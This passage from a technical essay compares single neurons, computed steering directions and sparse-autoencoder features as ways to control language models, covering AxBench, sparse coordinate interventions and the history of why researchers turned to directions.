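*TopK Language Models* enforces sparsity more directly by keeping only the 64 largest of 1,024 or 2,048 values in all but the last two layers and setting the rest to zero. The "neurons" here are coordinates of the residual stream. To measure how selective they are, the researchers computed the entropy of each neuron's average activation over the vocabulary. It was between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers, compared with as much as 9.5 in ordinary models. With natural logarithms, a drop from 9.4 to 6.5 is like narrowing an even spread over 12,000 tokens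 to about 670.

Some of this drop is automatic, because a neuron that is zero most of the time can't respond to every token. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a single meaning. A neuron active only on "cat" and "car" would have extremely low entropy but would still be a standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated meanings.

The sparse models also predicted text less well. In the narrower 24-layer model, perplexity on held-out text rose from 11.8 to 15.0. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 56% to 31% in that model and from 64% to 33% in the wider one. *TopK Language Models* describes accuracy as largely on par with ordinary models, which is true of some other benchmarks but not of ARC-Easy. The example in which one neuron made the model write about work is evidence that training can produce neurons that are easier to use, but the training also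 made these models considerably less capable.

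## Neurons and directions compared as controls

Setting a neuron to a chosen value adds a multiple of its output vector to the model's activations. Training has already fixed that vector, so controlling a property this way requires finding a neuron whose vector has the desired effect. Another method is to compute a direction from examples of the property and add that, as Klerings and colleagues did for tense. Because both methods add a vector to the activations, we can compare how large a change each one needs for the same effect and what else the change disturbs.

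### Computing a direction from two sets of texts

The simplest way to get a direction needs one set of texts with the property and one without. We run every text through the model, record the activations at one layer, average them within each set, and subtract:

d = (mean activations with the property) − (mean activations without it)

Suppose a layer has only four neurons and we want warmer replies. Two warm and two neutral replies give these activations:

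| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Warm reply B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Neutral reply A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neutral reply B | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean of the warm replies | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean of the neutral replies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No single neuron separates the warm replies from the neutral ones, because on each neuron some neutral reply has a value at least as high as a warm reply's. The sum of all four neurons' values does separate them, since it is 6 and 8 for the warm replies and 4 and 2 for the neutral ones.

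To apply the direction, we add a multiple of it at every position while the model writes:

h → h + α · d

A dose of α = 1 moves the activations of an average neutral reply to those of an average warm one.

### The dose one neuron needs

Suppose the later layers read four properties from these neurons, each as a sum with its own pattern of signs. The table compares adding the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) with raising neuron 1 far enough to get the same increase in warmth:

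| Property | How later layers compute it | Direction added once | Neuron 1 raised by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ | +4 | +4 |
| Past tense | h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ | 0 | +4 |
| French | h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ | 0 | +4 |
| Question | h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄ | 0 | +4 |

The single neuron needs four times the dose, and it raises the other three properties by as much as it raises warmth. Starting from the neutral average, adding the direction gives (2, 2, 2, 1), which is the average warm reply. Raising neuron 1 instead gives (5, 1, 1, 0), which is outside the range of the four replies, since none of them had a value above 3.

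With n neurons instead of four, the single neuron needs n times the dose, and the whole change is √n times as long. That makes it twice as long for four neurons and 100 times as long for 10,000.

In a transformer's residual stream, the comparison between a neuron and a direction depends on the cosine between the neuron's output vector and that direction. If the cosine is 0.1, the neuron's change has to be ten times as long as a change made directly along the direction to move the stream equally far along it, and nearly all of the neuron's change is perpendicular to the direction. A vector as long as the stream is within the range of doses in the *Neuron Persona Library*, but at this cosine, adding it would move the stream along the desired direction by only a tenth of the stream's length.

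If only neuron 1 carried the property, the difference of means would be close to (1, 0, 0, 0), and adding the direction would be the same as adding to that neuron. So directions should do at least as well as single neurons whenever the examples produce a good direction.

### What else gets into a direction

The examples may differ in more than one way. If our warm replies also contained more questions, the difference might be (2, 0, 0, 2), which is the warmth pattern plus the question pattern. Adding it would raise both properties by 4. Poorly chosen examples can also lead a search for neurons to the wrong neuron, but they can't change any neuron's output vector.

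Chance differences between the texts also add up across coordinates. Suppose each set has 100 texts and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 across texts, so that the difference of means has a typical error of 0.14 per coordinate. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 2,304 coordinates, and independent errors in all of them would form a vector of length about 6.8. If the true difference has the same length, about half of the direction's squared length is noise. Dropping the coordinates that barely differ would remove much of this noise, which is one reason changing a well-chosen subset of coordinates might work better than changing all of them.

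Averaging also hides the rare, extreme activations through which a feed-forward neuron normally acts. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If a neuron reaches 5 on 2% of the tokens in warm text and is zero on the rest, its average is 0.1. A direction computed from these averages would add 0.1 to the neuron at every token instead of 5 at a few.

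Researchers can instead train a steering vector by gradient descent to make the model more likely to write a set of target replies. Hewitt argues that vectors trained this way steer better than differences of means and damage the text less. This method requires target replies and a training run, whereas a difference of means requires only averages.

Hewitt's experiments are also evidence against the four-neuron example's assumption that later layers read each property as a simple sum. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model well towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Ordinary directions may combine more predictably, but the effect of a direction or a set of neurons may still differ from the sum of the effects of its parts.

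### Setting one learned feature

Sparse-autoencoder features fall between neurons and computed directions. The autoencoder rewrites a model's activations x in two steps. Its encoder computes a long list of feature activations z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, most of which are zero on any one token. Its decoder has a fixed vector w for each feature, and reconstructs the activations as

x̂ = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + … + b

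where b is a constant vector. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping few features active. It uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the usual way to set a feature. They compute the reconstruction error x − x̂, replace the feature's activation z with a chosen value c, reconstruct the activations from the altered list, and add the error back. Everything except the altered feature cancels, so the result is

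x → x + (c − z) · w

Overwriting a neuron's activation a with c changes the stream by (c − a) · v, which has exactly the same form as a change along w. As with the sentiment neuron, someone sets one number, and the rest of the state stays the same until the next layer. The difference is that v comes from the model's own training, while a separate network learned w from recurring patterns in the activations.

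The vector w is usually spread over many coordinates. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, lists one from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that responds to words about safety and security. Its largest coordinate accounts for only 0.5% of the sum of its coordinates' absolute values. That is about ten times the 0.05% that each of the model's 2,048 coordinates would have in an even spread, but setting any one coordinate would still reproduce very little of the feature.

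In the best-known demonstration, from May 2024, Anthropic researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its highest observed value and asked the model about its physical form, the model generated a reply in which it was the bridge. The example of control is striking, but like the replies in the *Neuron Persona Library*, it doesn't show how often the method works or what else it disrupts.

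*i am the golden gate bridge*, a blog post about the research, stresses a practical advantage of the autoencoder, which needs training only once per model. After that, looking for a feature usually takes little time or compute, and researchers can come across features they hadn't thought to look for. A difference of means requires new examples for every property but no autoencoder. Using individual neurons requires neither new examples nor an autoencoder, although someone still has to find the right neuron.

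### How features did on AxBench

*AxBench* (2025) tested features against other methods of steering on the same task. Its concepts are short descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, such as "references to churches and religious institutions". The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

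score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so something like the Golden Gate demonstration would score badly if the model talked about the bridge instead of answering.

Simple methods outperformed the features on the benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen report that asking the model in the prompt to include the concept worked much better than setting features, and better than LoRA, which retrains the model through small additions to its weights. They argue that prompting has an unfair advantage because the models were trained to follow instructions. The comparison may be unfair to features as a scientific tool, but someone who only wants a certain kind of text can also use a prompt.

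The labels may explain part of the poor result. *AxBench* relied on automatically written labels, and a label that describes what activates a feature can be a poor guide to how the feature changes the output. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, describes how two features can be active on the same prompt but affect entirely different later features, so that only one influences the answer. A language model was modestly better at guessing which feature would have a steering effect when it could see these later features. As with neurons, a feature whose activity predicts a concept may not produce that concept in the text.

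Jørgensen and Hansen tried to close this gap with labelled data. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through Gemma 2 and looked for features whose activity matched the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. For each feature, they used the best of 20 strengths instead of one strength for all features. With these changes, features came close to LoRA's published *AxBench* score but still scored below prompting.

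The comparison with prompting is fairer than the one with LoRA, since Jørgensen and Hansen tested both methods on the same concepts and instructions. For LoRA they used the published score, which covers the benchmark's own concepts. They had already found a good feature for each of their 50 concepts, so the features had an easier task. Their result shows that some features are good controls and that labelled data can help to find them, but not that a user who starts with a particular concept will find a feature for it.

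### Neurons and features in subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with features more directly by asking how many of each a model needs for one piece of grammar. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The athlete that the managers" and measured how far the score of the right verb form exceeded that of the wrong one. They then kept a chosen set of units at their normal values and replaced all the others with their averages. They measured the result by

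faithfulness = (margin with only the set kept − margin with nothing kept) / (normal margin − margin with nothing kept)

If the normal margin is 4, the margin with everything averaged is 0, and the margin with only the chosen set left intact is 3.6, the faithfulness is 0.9. The opposite test averaged only the chosen set, to see whether the rest of the model could perform the task without it.

Both tests gave nearly perfect results with sets of about 200 feed-forward neurons, which were about as small as the sets of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues took the neurons and features from the same model, chose both with the same methods and the same 300 pairs of training sentences, and tested both on the same 40 held-out pairs for each type of sentence.

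Neurons looked worse in earlier work because many researchers had used the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, which is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, instead of the neurons' own activations. In a comparison on the same sentences, sets of output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than sets of neurons. This is good evidence for the privileged-basis argument, because the two versions describe the same layer and differ mainly in whether a nonlinear function has just acted on each coordinate.

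The method of choosing units also mattered. Neurons still did somewhat worse than features with integrated gradients, the method Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which traces the answer back to the units responsible, using linear approximations of the network's nonlinear steps.

The figure of 200 may overstate the number of distinct neurons, because Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units. Their test also keeps neurons at their normal values instead of setting them to new ones, which makes it closer to the need test than to the production test. They tested production with questions that require the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons carried particular steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing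 these neurons changed the model's answer.

The set of features was no smaller than the set of neurons, so an autoencoder doesn't obviously reduce the number of units needed for this kind of behaviour. Because both sets had many members, this comparison doesn't show how a single feature compares with a single neuron.

### Steering with 64 coordinates

The strongest results for changing a few coordinates instead of adding a full steering vector come from Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*. They wanted models to carry out a task, such as translating a word into French, from a prompt that contained the word but no instructions or examples. Their method has four steps:

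1. For each coordinate, compute the difference of means between prompts with ten solved examples and prompts with none.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much adding this difference would raise the score of the right answer.
3. Start with the n coordinates that have the largest estimated effects.
4. Adjust both the choice of coordinates and the dose for each, in up to 50 steps, and repeat the search from several starting points.

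Step 4 is necessary because changes can interact. Suppose a later part of the model multiplies two activations that are both 1. Raising either one by 2 increases the product from 1 to 3, but raising both increases it to 9, rather than the 5 expected from adding their separate effects. In one French translation test by Ernst and colleagues, some of the 16 coordinates with the largest estimated benefits lowered the right answer's score when changed alone.

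They compared the method with function vectors, which are directions made by averaging the outputs of the attention heads that matter most across many tasks. Six of the 12 tasks were "abstractive", meaning that the model had to produce something absent from the prompt, such as a country's capital. The other six were "extractive", such as picking out the fruit from a list. These are the average accuracies on new items:

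| Method | Llama 3.2, abstractive | Qwen 3, abstractive | Llama 3.2, extractive | Qwen 3, extractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2% | 4% | 28% | 3% |
| Function vector, a third of the way through the model | 36% | 16% | 43% | 41% |
| Function vector, best layer for each task | 57% | 33% | 63% | 43% |
| 64 coordinates, without step 4 | 66% | 53% | 73% | 65% |
| 64 coordinates, full method | 89% | 87% | 98% | 98% |

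In Gemma 3, whose design doesn't allow function vectors in their usual form, 64 coordinates reached 86% and 96%. Using thousands of coordinates instead of 64 added at most three percentage points in any model. On many tasks, 4 to 32 coordinates were enough.

These numbers are impressive, since 64 coordinates are only 0.04% of the 147,456 available in Qwen 3. But they don't show that neurons are better controls than directions, because Ernst and colleagues fitted their doses to the right answers for each task, while function vectors come from averages without this fitting. The row without step 4 is a somewhat fairer comparison, and its advantage over the best function vectors is only 9 to 22 percentage points. Even that version used gradients to pick the coordinates and tuned an overall dose.

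The comparison was also uneven because the new method could use all layers at once, so Ernst and colleagues ran it in a single layer too. With fewer than 64 coordinates, spreading them over several layers worked considerably better, but with 64 or more, one layer was enough for effective control. In Llama and Qwen, adding fixed amounts to coordinates in one attention layer is equivalent to adding one steering vector to the residual stream, just as the output vectors of a set of neurons add up to one vector. So a single optimised direction can do these tasks well. The function vectors probably did poorly because of how they were computed, not because they were directions.

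Ernst and colleagues also use "neuron" loosely, to mean a coordinate of an attention head's output before the layer maps it into the residual stream. No nonlinear function acts on these coordinates one at a time, so in theory they are no more a privileged basis than those of the residual stream. The method might therefore work about as well with 64 coordinates of a randomly rotated head, and it would be useful to test this. If it did, the result would show how much an optimiser can achieve with 64 adjustable numbers rather than that individual coordinates mean anything.

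The 12 tasks measure only the first token of the answer. For longer text, Ernst and colleagues used *AxBench*, with 500 concepts for each of two Gemma-2 models. The method scored about as well as recent trained steering vectors when it used as many coordinates as the residual stream has (2,304 or 3,584), and also when it used 1,024. With 64, it scored lower but still matched some of the methods that change every coordinate. All the methods had the benchmark's labelled examples available, but Ernst and colleagues took some of the competing scores from the *AxBench* paper instead of rerunning those methods. Their search also takes more computation than methods that compute a vector in one pass.

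The *AxBench* results suggest that some of the chosen coordinates have little to do with the particular concept. Ernst and colleagues looked at the 256-coordinate sets for 150 concepts that they had steered successfully in the larger model. The same 81 coordinates appeared in more than 80% of these sets, even though the concepts ranged from grammar to religion. The researchers suggest that these coordinates help the model express concepts in general.

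Another possible explanation is the source of the examples. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote the 72 texts that contained it, while the 72 texts without it were unsteered model outputs. If GPT-4o-mini has a recognisable style, that style would be part of the difference between the two groups of texts for every concept, just as questions were for warmth. The remaining coordinates do seem to carry information about the concept, because related concepts tended to have similar sets of coordinates. One group of related concepts included musical instruments, food and social gatherings.

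### Choosing neurons without labelled examples

Shone and Dunlap compared trained methods with feed-forward neurons chosen without labelled examples. For each neuron, they had the passages that activate it most, an automatically written description, and the words that its output vector promotes according to the J-lens. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search used this information to pick neurons for a given purpose. They then used the neurons' output vectors as steering vectors, and report that these vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did.

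The same approach was less successful at detecting harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The sentiment neuron showed the opposite pattern, predicting sentiment much better than it controlled it. Part of the reason may be that Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what they add as well as by what activates them.

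The labelled data gives the trained methods an advantage in this comparison. But to choose neurons, someone has to run the model on a large collection of text, generate a description for every neuron, and search hundreds of thousands of candidates. Most of this work, like training an autoencoder, only has to be done once for each model. A user who needs to control one property and already has a hundred labelled examples would probably find it quicker to compute a direction.

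A neuron can match a trained steering vector, even though chance alone wouldn't provide good candidates. If the output vectors of all 36,864 feed-forward neurons in the smallest GPT-2 pointed in random directions, the one closest to a given steering vector or its opposite would typically have an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.15. Producing the same movement along the steering vector would then take a change six or seven times as large, mostly in other directions. So if neurons steer about as well as trained vectors, either training has aligned some of their output vectors with useful properties, or quite different vectors can produce the same behaviour.

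### A direction with a neuron's gate

An ordinary steering vector has the same strength at every token, whereas a neuron adds its output vector only when the text activates it. Researchers can also make a direction's effect depend on the text. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the math performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often got stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote pairs of short texts with and without repetition, built a direction for looping from them, and used that direction to edit the model's feed-forward weights.

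Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that this edit is a form of steering in which the strength of the push depends on the current activations y:

y → y + (u · y) · d

Here d is the fixed direction, and u determines how strongly the edit pushes along it. A feed-forward neuron adds σ(w · x) · v, so the edit resembles adding a new neuron to the model, with u in place of w, d in place of v, and no nonlinear function. When Wang and colleagues kept Astra's direction but trained u, the edit worked even better. They also found that Astra's short artificial texts gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's attempts to solve problems, perhaps because the artificial pairs differed almost only in repetition.

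## Why researchers turned from neurons to directions

Researchers who control a language model through its activations now mostly add directions. Ernst and colleagues describe the typical method as shifting every activation at once, and they treat this as an assumption of the field rather than a finding. The usual explanation for the move away from single neurons is an argument with four steps:

1. Most neurons mix unrelated meanings.
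2. Setting a mixed neuron writes the whole mixture into the text.
3. We can choose a direction that writes only one meaning.
4. Directions are therefore the better controls.

Arora and colleagues write that researchers turned to methods such as sparse autoencoders because concepts need not correspond to individual neurons, an idea they credit to a 1986 paper by Smolensky.

The explanation contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that directions are better because neurons mix meanings. The second is that researchers switched to directions for this reason.

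### Can a direction write only one meaning?

Evidence from 2026 has weakened the claim that most neurons mix meanings, and a neuron that responds to several things may still output only one meaning. The claim about directions depends on why neurons mix meanings, although it seems less open to doubt.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Changing either neuron affects both features. Adding (0.71, 0.71) to the neurons' activations raises the first feature by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, because the two directions are at right angles.

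Now take the earlier example of superposition, in which two neurons held three features: praise at (1, 0), French at (−0.5, 0.87) and football at (−0.5, −0.87). Adding a vector (x, y) leaves French and football unchanged only if

−0.5x + 0.87y = 0

−0.5x − 0.87y = 0

Adding these equations gives x = 0, and then y = 0 too, so no vector changes praise alone. The same problem usually arises when a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, because no direction is at right angles to all the other features.

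Superposition, the best-known reason for distrusting neurons, also rules out directions that are completely free of side effects. But a layer has a fixed number of neurons and infinitely many directions, so someone with good examples should still often find a direction with smaller side effects than any neuron has.

If mixed neurons had driven the change, we would expect the early papers on changing many activations to mention them, and to have appeared after the evidence for mixing became well known. Olah and colleagues made the cat-and-car neuron famous in 2020, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues published their superposition paper in 2022.

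### Correcting verb agreement with a classifier

In *Under the Hood* (August 2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues changed many activations of an LSTM language model to correct its grammar. The model, which had two layers of 650 units, sometimes assigned a higher probability to the wrong verb form when other nouns came between the subject and the verb. The researchers trained classifiers to predict from the activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. They then ran the model up to the subject, adjusted its outputs and memory cells to make the classifiers' predictions more accurate, and ran it on the rest of the sentence.

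If the classifier is a logistic regression trained with the usual log loss, the adjustment to the activations h is

h → h + η · (y − p) · w

Here w is the classifier's list of weights, p is its predicted probability that the verb is plural, and y is 1 if the verb should be plural and 0 if it should be singular. Giulianelli and colleagues set η to 0.5. For a plural verb, the rule adds 0.45 · w if p is 0.1, but only 0.05 · w if p is 0.9. The rule therefore adds a direction to the network's state, and adds more of it when the state leads the classifier further from the correct answer.

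Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The gain on ordinary sentences was only three more correct answers out of 41, though Giulianelli and colleagues call the effect on verbs very large. The 18 extra correct answers among 369 nonsense sentences are better evidence. The adjustment also used the right answer for each sentence, so the method couldn't correct mistakes unless the answer was already known.

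The researchers wanted to show that their classifiers had found information the network uses rather than accidental patterns. They never mention mixed neurons. A classifier trained on all the activations gives each one a weight, so using it to correct the network's state changes them all, even if no one has decided against intervening on single neurons. Single neurons were not obviously useless for this task, either. A year later, Lakretz and colleagues found two units that mattered a great deal for verb agreement in an LSTM of the same size.

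### Plug-and-play language models

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method for controlling the topic and sentiment of text from GPT-2 without the expense of retraining it. PPLM combines the language model with a much smaller attribute model, which estimates how well the text fits a desired attribute. The attribute model can be a list of words or a one-layer classifier.

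PPLM changes the model's stored history H, which holds the values that attention layers use to look back at earlier tokens. Before choosing each new token, the program starts with a change ΔH of zero and updates it, usually 3 to 10 times, by the rule

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

where g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH). The gradient lists how quickly the log-probability of the attribute rises as each number in the history rises, and ‖g‖ is its length. The step size α and the exponent γ control how far each update goes. If g is (3, 4), its length is 5. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the update adds (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1 however steep the gradient is. With γ = 0, it adds (0.3, 0.4).

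Following this gradient alone soon produces bad text, so PPLM also penalises changes that move the predictions far from the original model's. As a further safeguard, it gives each token a weight of

(changed probability)^k · (original probability)^(1 − k)

with k between 0.8 and 0.95, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the change raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5. With k = 0.9, its weight is about 0.27. A token with a probability of 0.5 both before and after would have a weight of 0.5.

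PPLM doesn't use a fixed steering vector, because it computes a new gradient for every token. But it does change many activations at once, and Dathathri and colleagues don't list mixed neurons among their reasons for the design. They borrowed the approach from a system for generating images, and they changed only the history because the past affects the model's later predictions only through it. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every number in the history, so picking out a few neurons would have been extra work. The method suggests that this also influenced their choice, though that is an inference.

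### Vectors that reproduce a sentence

The term "steering vector" for language models comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They asked whether adding a single vector to GPT-2's activations could make it write a particular sentence. For each sentence, they started with a random vector z and used gradient descent to maximise

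log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, z) + …

where the x's are the sentence's tokens. The weights of the model stayed fixed. When they added the best vector in the middle layers, the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly.

They then used these vectors to change the sentiment of sentences. They found one vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, averaged each group, and took the difference between the averages. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" changed "bland" to "tasty". When they steered toward negative sentiment instead, a multiplier of 1.5 made the model repeat that the taste was bitter, while a multiplier of 2 produced "the taste is unpleasant". The method remained competitive with only 10 sentences in each group.

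Subramani and colleagues say they chose to change hidden states because earlier methods of this kind, including PPLM, had worked. Their argument doesn't rely on mixed neurons, and they cite neither the sentiment-neuron paper nor Bau and colleagues' translation experiments.

Their original task also called for many adjustable numbers. When they restricted the vector to fewer than GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the BLEU score of the reproduced sentences fell:

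| Adjustable numbers | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 192 | 43 |
| 384 | 83 |
| 576 | 94 |
| 768 | 100 |

A single neuron provides only one number to adjust, so setting it couldn't realistically select one sentence out of all possible sentences, even if every neuron had exactly one meaning.

### The reasons given in 2023

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made steering much simpler in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtract a model's activations on one prompt, such as "Hate", from its activations on another, such as "Love". (This is a different group from the Turner, Wu and Batson who studied interference weights.) Their main motive was that prompts may not bring out everything a model can do. They also stressed the method's speed, since it needs no gradient descent and they found most of their example prompt pairs within minutes.

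Their account of earlier steering work covers weight changes, gradient searches and differences between prompts, but not setting the values of single neurons. Like Subramani and colleagues, they don't cite the work on the sentiment neuron or the translation neurons. They had no general objection to intervening on single units, since several of them had previously redirected a small maze-solving network by changing one activation.

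They come closest to the usual explanation when they cite the superposition paper for the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. But they don't use the paper to argue against neurons, which are also directions. The passage also comes from a later revision with experiments on Llama 3, a model from 2024, so it may not reflect what they thought in 2023.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) instead wanted to make language models give true answers more often. A classifier that read LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy in answering questions. This suggested that the model contained information it wasn't using. Because other researchers had found meaningful directions in activations, Li and colleagues looked for one associated with truth.

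Li and colleagues still wanted the change to be localised, so they altered only the attention heads whose activations best predicted truth, which would disturb the model less. They also found that truth wasn't confined to one direction, because a second classifier did better than chance even when they forced its direction to be at right angles to the first one's. They make no claims about the mechanism and don't justify their method by saying that neurons are mixed.

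Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest support for the usual explanation in *Representation Engineering*, where they contrast two views from neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view is that thinking results from connections between individual neurons, while the Hopfieldian view is that it results from patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They argue that the Sherringtonian view explains simple mechanisms well but has struggled with more complex phenomena, and they wanted to control complex properties such as honesty and power-seeking. They also criticize methods that look for inputs that strongly activate one neuron, because these methods ignore that representations are distributed, and they cite the superposition paper among others on this point.

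This is a real argument against relying on single neurons, but it is more about properties spread across many neurons than about neurons that respond to several unrelated things. It would apply equally if honesty were spread over a thousand neurons that did nothing else. Zou and colleagues also mention the sentiment neuron as a sign that networks develop meaningful internal structure.

They add that networks can often still work after whole layers are removed, which they consider incompatible with explaining networks purely by circuits. That finding is weak evidence about control, since setting Suau and colleagues' topic units was useful even though the model could work without them.

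The comparison with the brain also has limits. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a 2026 post, links neuroscientists' growing interest in populations of neurons to technology that let them record more neurons at once. That reason doesn't apply to language models, because researchers have always been able to record every activation in a language model they can run. Even so, the contrast between populations and individual neurons caught on. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, introduces representation engineering as studying a global population of neurons instead of breaking the network into individual units.

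### Changing a different part of the network

The shift from LSTMs to transformers may also have led researchers to work with directions. Radford and colleagues and Bau and colleagues set the values of individual LSTM units. LSTMs have a privileged basis, which means their architecture gives some reason to expect individual units to be meaningful. Turner and colleagues changed the residual stream of transformers, which in theory has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to search it for a meaningful coordinate.

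In practice, the residual stream's coordinates differ widely in scale, as Caples and Neuhaus discuss, but a coordinate with large values doesn't necessarily have a clear meaning. Elhage and colleagues ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes of these differences in scale in their model.

The dates fit this explanation reasonably well, but it is still an inference, because neither Turner and colleagues nor Li and colleagues say they chose directions because the coordinates lacked meaning. Turner and colleagues chose where to intervene by what worked best, and Li and colleagues by what disturbed the model least. Giulianelli and colleagues had already changed many activations in an LSTM, where there is more reason to expect single units to be meaningful. Transformers also have feed-forward neurons, and Suau and colleagues were setting the values of those in 2020. The architecture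 made directions a natural choice in the residual stream, but researchers didn't have to work there.

### The cost of finding a neuron

The papers give much better support for the explanation that directions take little data and computation to find. Turner and colleagues needed as few as two prompts for a steering vector, and Li and colleagues needed as few as 40 examples. The *gpt2 steering paper announcement* calls it unusual that the method uses no gradient descent and no training data beyond the pair of prompts.

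Finding a neuron from two prompts would be much harder. Suppose the right neuron's activation differs by 2 between them, while every other neuron's differs by chance, with a standard deviation of 1. About 4.6% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 feed-forward neurons, or roughly 14,000, would then differ by more than 2 in either direction and look more promising than the right one. Averaging over 100 pairs of prompts would reduce the standard deviation of the chance differences to 0.1, and the right neuron would stand out clearly.

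A direction made from two prompts also contains chance differences between them. But researchers can use all of its coordinates instead of selecting a few, so the direction keeps whatever part of the difference belongs to the desired property. It can work as long as the rest doesn't disrupt the model too much.

The advantage shrinks when more examples are available. Chawla and Dhiman found a usable neuron with eight pairs of replies, although they needed several exploratory rounds. Using a direction also takes some searching, because the user has to choose a layer and how strongly to apply the direction. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method less convenient than writing a prompt.

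The papers show that researchers wanted methods that needed few resources, but not that they had compared directions with neurons and found that directions needed fewer. Turner and colleagues compared the resources their method needed with those needed for retraining and for finding vectors by gradient descent. Subramani and colleagues noted that their method needed fewer labelled examples than other methods of changing sentiment.

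### Word vectors and smiles

Many researchers already knew how to work with directions. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on word vectors could solve some analogies. In the standard example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Image-generation researchers later made faces smile by adding a smile direction. Turner and colleagues name both as predecessors.

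In theory, the individual coordinates of a word vector, like those of the residual stream, have no special status. A researcher who started from word vectors would therefore have had no reason to look for a "royalty" coordinate, and would have been more likely to think in terms of directions.

The early control papers also drew on methods that already worked with whole vectors. Dathathri and colleagues adapted their method from image generation, and Subramani and colleagues compared theirs with systems that encode a sentence as a vector and change its style by changing that vector. These citations are good evidence of where the ideas came from. They also suggest that "turned from neurons" is partly misleading, since much of the work on directions seems to have come from people who had never relied on single neurons. The citations don't show whether the same researchers would have used neurons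 if word vectors had never become popular.

### The failures with number and gender

There is little evidence that Bau and colleagues' low success rates with number and gender put Subramani and colleagues or Turner and colleagues off controlling text through a few neurons, since neither group cites those experiments. The dates make such an influence possible for work from PPLM onwards. Giulianelli and colleagues were changing many activations to correct number agreement in the same year that Bau and colleagues published their preprint, and they don't mention a failed attempt with single neurons.

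The failures are more relevant to whether researchers were right to turn from neurons to directions, because they give a practical reason to try changing more activations. Fixed noun genders and information at other words may explain some of the failures, though.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation fits sparse autoencoders much better than steering vectors. *Towards Monosemanticity* presented sparse autoencoders in 2023 as a way to break mixed neurons into features with clearer meanings, and Arora and colleagues refer to this work when they describe the turn away from neurons. Ernst and colleagues write that such methods assume the original neurons aren't sparse enough. The main purpose of sparse autoencoders was to understand models, but each learned feature also gave researchers a direction for steering, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration of 2024.

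Researchers therefore came to use directions to control language models by at least two routes. Those who wanted to change a model's output were already adding vectors because the method took little compute, was convenient and had precedent. Others wanted to understand what a model's neurons meant, and a central concern for them was that one neuron could have several meanings. Attributing the second group's reasons to the first makes the rejection of neurons look more deliberate than the papers suggest.
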